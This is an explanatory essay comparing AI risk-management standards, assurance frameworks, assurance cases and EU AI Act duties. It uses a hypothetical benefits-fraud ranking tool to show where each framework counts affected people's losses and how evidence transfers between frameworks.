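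ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is guidance on AI impact assessments. It focuses on how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society. ISO (2025) presents it as a complement to the other two AI standards. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) lists it as not certifiable.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST is voluntary and has four functions. For the benefits tool, they might work like this:

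- Govern: the department names the official who answers for the tool and decides how it will handle AI risks in general.
- Map: staff describe how caseworkers will use the ranking and discover that a wrongly flagged claimant could lose their home.
- Measure: testers estimate how often this happens and to whom.
- Manage: the department decides whether to add a second check, change the tool or switch it off.

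Governing continues throughout, while the other functions can apply to one system at a particular stage. NIST doesn't certify organisations against the framework.

The two older safety standards are narrower in scope. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, including software that counts as a device. The manufacturer identifies hazards, controls the risks and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Regulators and auditors normally examine this work when they review a device or its manufacturer, so manufacturers have little need for a separate certificate.

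IEC 61508 covers functional safety, or whether electronic safety equipment, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system, works when needed. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and the tolerated probability of failure falls about tenfold from each level to the next. Specialist bodies certify products against the standard.

Robbins and colleagues based MITRE's assurance plan partly on the safety plans used with IEC 61508.

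### The standards beside the assurance frameworks

| Standard or framework | Object assessed | Source of criteria | Whose losses count | Evidence | Independence of assessor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | An organisation's risks | The organisation | Mainly the organisation's | Its own records | None required | Decisions on treating risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | The standard, plus the organisation's own risk criteria | Both the organisation's and other people's | Policies and records that auditors can sample | Outside body, for a certificate | Certificate |
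| ISO/IEC 42005 | An AI system's effects | The organisation, with guidance | Affected people's | A documented assessment | None required | Impact assessment |
| NIST framework | AI risks, across an organisation or in one system | The organisation's risk tolerance | Both | Suggested tests and documents | None required | No set form |
| ISO 14971 | A medical device | The manufacturer, within the law | Patients' and other people's, plus property and the environment | Risk management file | Depends on the regulator | Judgement on residual risk |
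| IEC 61508 | A safety function | The risk reduction needed | Mainly people at physical risk | Analyses and tests, stricter at higher levels | Greater at higher levels | Safety integrity level |
| UK guidance | A system or organisation | Five principles, standards and regulators | Both | Depends on the technique | Optional | No set form |
| MITRE | A system in its setting | The client, from 66 needs | Stakeholders', as the client rates them | Interviews, then tests | None required | Ranked needs and an assurance plan |
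| Canada | A system that affects administrative decisions | The government | Mainly affected people's | 106 answers, with proof on request | Peer review from level II | Published impact level |
| Australia | A use of AI | The government's questions | Affected people's, plus public confidence | Ratings and written answers | Approving officer in the agency | Risk rating and approval |
| US federal rules | A high-impact use | The government, though the agency judges risk | Mainly affected people's | Tests and an impact assessment | Uninvolved reviewer in the agency | Signed risk acceptance |
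| AI Verify | A system and its management | The framework; the organisation sets thresholds | Both | Mostly documents, with up to five technical tests | None required | Checklist and test results |

Most of the assurance frameworks let an organisation assess itself, whereas certification against ISO/IEC 42001 requires an outside body. The two groups therefore differ less in how independent their assessments are than the word "assurance" might suggest.

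The clearest difference is in whose losses count. ISO 31000 covers "managing risk faced by organizations" (ISO, 2018), so a claimant's eviction counts only if it affects the department's objectives. If one objective is to pay everyone what they are owed, each wrongly stopped payment is a failure. But a department whose only objective is to save money might record an eviction in its risk register as a legal cost or bad publicity.

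NIST counts harm to people directly but leaves the organisation to decide how much is tolerable. In NIST's *Govern*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, the usual risk score is impact multiplied by likelihood, and the organisation compares it with its own risk tolerance. NIST suggests that organisations collect feedback from people affected by AI and give them a way to contest its results but, at least in its advice on risk levels, not that those people help set the tolerance.

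### Managing a risk and convincing an outsider

Suppose an experienced team leader at the benefits department rechecks every claim before a payment stops. She catches most of the tool's mistakes but keeps no record of them. The department is managing the risk fairly well, but nobody outside the office has reason to believe it. Another department might have a 60-page risk register with a named owner for every entry. That would impress a visitor even if the owners had not opened the register since the launch.

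A manager can also act on weaker evidence than an outsider should accept. If successful appeals fell from 40 a year to 10 after the department introduced a second check, the manager might sensibly keep the check without investigating further. A claimants' organisation would want to know whether mistakes had become rarer or people had stopped appealing, perhaps because a new letter put the appeal instructions on the back page. To find out, the department could ask an independent reviewer to re-examine a random sample of 200 of the year's 1,000 stopped payments. If 10 were wrong, the best estimate for the year would be 50 mistakes, five times the number of successful appeals.

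ISO promotes its general standard partly as a way to reassure investors and customers that an organisation is ready for uncertainty. This seems optimistic because, without certification, outsiders have only the organisation's word that it follows the guidance. Even an organisation that follows it closely can choose criteria that outsiders would reject.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a claims-based process for the US Department of Defense, calls a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the supporting case. Two equally safe systems could therefore differ in whether they are assured. The result also depends heavily on who counts as a relevant stakeholder. If the benefits department included ministers but not claimants, it could meet the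 definition without convincing anyone who might lose money.

### Does assurance add effectiveness?

AI assurance also covers effectiveness, performance requirements and low-severity harms that may affect only how well a system works, which Robbins and colleagues claim is a "unique feature". They also argue that assurance puts more emphasis on mission needs, meaning what the organisation wants the system to achieve, than conventional risk management does.

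Most of this is true when the comparison is with safety standards. A functional safety engineer would have little interest in how much fraud a tool finds. Kapusta and colleagues similarly observe that much of the literature on risk deals only with physical harm. ISO 14971 is a partial exception, because a manufacturer may have to weigh a device's medical benefits against its risks.

The claim is much weaker against ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. "Mission needs" looks largely like another name for objectives. If the department bought the tool to find more fraud, the possibility that it would find none is an ordinary risk under that definition. ISO also expects organisations to look for opportunities, not only threats. Under NIST's map function, organisations similarly compare a system's expected benefits and costs with appropriate benchmarks.

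Low-severity harms are the least convincing addition. The general standards don't exclude them, and MITRE's own risk matrix never rates them above low risk, so they would exceed the client's risk tolerance only if it were set at very low.

MITRE's argument about emphasis is more convincing. Robbins and colleagues point out that the general risks of a widely used AI model may be well understood while its risks in a particular use are not. For example, a department that bought such a model to summarise benefit claims would learn little from the developer's safety tests about whether the summaries left out a claimant's illness.

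There is also a practical reason to consider safety, security and effectiveness together. In one example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by feeding it misleading sensor data, so the robot is still unsafe even though both reviews look satisfactory.

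### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers developed the method for safety-critical systems, where people often call it a "safety case". Britain, for example, has regulations on safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends the method to organisations that need to explain how they built and used an AI system. ICO's *Annexe 5* describes four main parts:

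- A goal, such as fairness or safety, which comes from an assessment of the system's risks and impacts.
- Claims about the properties the system must have to reach the goal. One of the ICO's examples is that the outcome a model predicts does not reflect underlying discrimination.
- Arguments that explain why the evidence supports each claim.
- Evidence, meaning objective and repeatable information that people recorded while they built or used the system.

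The author can add context, such as definitions and assumptions, and justify choosing a particular claim. A complicated claim may need several smaller ones beneath it, each with its own argument and evidence.

This lets the assessor combine a list of needs with an impact analysis. The analysis shows why a need matters in this use, and the claims restate that need in a form that a test can support or contradict.

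### A case for the benefits tool

Suppose the department wants to show that the benefit-claims tool's decisions are explainable. It has to define "explainable" before it collects evidence.

The tool only ranks claims, so its "decision" is the position it gives a claim. The caseworker's decision to stop a payment needs a separate explanation. The department might define "explained" as giving the claimant enough information to find a factual mistake in the reasons for the ranking. It would justify this definition on the grounds that a claimant who cannot find the mistake cannot correct it, and may lose her home. The case would cover the current version of the model and the types of claim the department tested.

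| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports its real reasons | If a reported detail raised the rank, removing that detail should lower it | Testers change the main detail in 300 past claims, and the rank falls in 285 |
| Caseworkers understand the reasons | Staff who understand a flag can pick out its main cause | Caseworkers choose correctly in at least 95 of 100 sample claims |
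| Claimants can use the explanation | A useful letter leads the reader to a mistake in the records | 20 people read letters about invented claims, each containing one wrong record, and 19 find it |
| Explanations stay correct | Tests on an old version may not apply to a new one | The change log shows that testers repeated the first test after every update |

All the figures are invented, but an assessor could still find plenty to question in them. In the 15 claims where the rank did not fall, the model might have been getting the same information from another detail, such as a new postcode as well as a change of address. The department would have to fix this or report the details together. The letter test is also small, so with 19 successes out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

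Kapusta and colleagues' process has three phases. The department would first write the claims, choose the kinds of evidence it needs and decide how reviewers will judge whether to accept the case. It would then test, improve and retest. For example, if internal codes in the letter kept 6 of the first 20 readers from finding the wrong record, the department would rewrite the letter and test it with new readers. Once the tool was in use, staff would monitor it and reopen the case after a major change or an unexpected problem.

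The process doesn't prescribe who reviews the case or what result is good enough. The department could accept 19 out of 20 on its own authority. If it wanted the case to convince claimants, it would do better to agree the threshold with their representatives before seeing the results.

The department could publish the four claims, the arguments and the overall results for the fraud tool without revealing details that would help someone avoid detection. The ICO suggests giving the people affected a plain summary and letting assessors examine confidential evidence separately.

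An assurance case can still mislead because its author decides which claims to include. None of these four claims addresses whether the tool's reasons are fair. One remedy would be to pay a reviewer to write the strongest case against the main claim, including any claims the author left out.

There is also little evidence here that the method improves AI systems. The ICO lists the method's advantages but doesn't report a trial. Kapusta and colleagues describe their steps only at a high level and acknowledge that people will need more detail before they can apply them.

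### Two legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal requirement. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. If a public authority in an EU country bought the benefits tool, the supplier would have to manage its risks under Article 9, and the authority would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights under Article 27.

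Both duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists some tools for access to essential public services as high-risk. The ranking tool would probably qualify because it helps decide whose benefits may stop and profiles individuals.

Under Article 9, the supplier has to run a continuous risk management process throughout the system's life:

1. Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
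2. Estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that emerge from monitoring after the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The supplier must also test the system against measures and thresholds it has defined in advance. This resembles ISO 31000, but the article protects other people, so a supplier that examined only its own finances and reputation would not comply.

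Article 9 covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Caseworkers who trust the ranking because they have 60 claims to review before lunch are largely the authority's problem. Article 27 helps to fill this gap. Before first using the tool, the authority must describe:

- how it will use the tool, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
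- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The authority must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems.

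These duties are not yet in force. An amending law dated 8 July 2026, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

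The amendments change how an authority can complete its assessment under Article 27, but leave Article 9 unchanged. The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for this assessment, possibly with an automated tool.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard for AI systems, on providers' quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be useful evidence of good management, but it does not carry the same presumption.

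Neither article guarantees an outside assessor. The supplier of a benefits tool can normally check its own compliance before selling it, and the authority does its own fundamental rights assessment. The law makes both tasks compulsory and lets a regulator examine the results, which is more than most of the voluntary frameworks offer.

### What one piece of work can do twice

Published mappings, or "crosswalks", match the requirements of one framework with those of another to help organisations that face several frameworks avoid repeating work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* lists NIST's functions alongside the corresponding Singaporean checks.

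Some matches would save effort. NIST wants organisations to manage risks from other companies' software and data, and organisations using AI Verify assess a supplier's claims about accuracy. If the benefits department tested the supplier's claims on its own records, it could use the results for both. Testing for bias throughout a system's life appears under four of the six headings in NIST's govern function, so one good set of tests could be used for several of them.

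Other matches in the crosswalk are too loose to rely on. It matches NIST's heading on diversity, inclusion and accessibility in the management of AI risks with, among other checks, whether software can detect unusual input data. That check might reveal that the tool's data included few claimants with a rare disability, but the department could pass it without involving any disabled people. The crosswalk also matches the heading on engagement with people who have a role in AI with retraining models on data from live use, which needn't involve talking to anyone.

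A legal rule can establish equivalence more firmly than a crosswalk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an authority that has already met part of Article 27 through a data protection impact assessment can refer to the relevant sections or copy them. High-risk systems that meet certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

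For the benefits tool, the possibilities might look like this:

| Existing work | Where it could serve again | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Check of claims data for errors and missing groups | NIST's framework, AI Verify and the supplier's work under Article 9 | Finding out what happens to people when the data are wrong |
| Data protection impact assessment | Parts of the Article 27 assessment | Effects on rights that the earlier assessment did not cover |
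| Test of whether the tool's stated reasons are correct | An assurance case, and the Australian form's question on explainability | Deciding whether the reasons are fair |
| Certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of accountability within the department | Any test of the tool itself |

Evidence usually transfers between frameworks better than conclusions. A 5% error rate holds in every framework if the system, the population and the definition of an error are the same. The judgement that 5% is acceptable may not transfer, because a department, a regulator and a claimants' organisation can each apply a different limit.

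Mappings also go out of date. The crosswalk uses version 1.0 of NIST's framework, which NIST is revising. It also includes a twelfth heading for AI Verify, "organizational considerations", and marks the entries under it as still in development. The current version of AI Verify has only 11 principles. A department that used the crosswalk today would have to check each match against the current texts.
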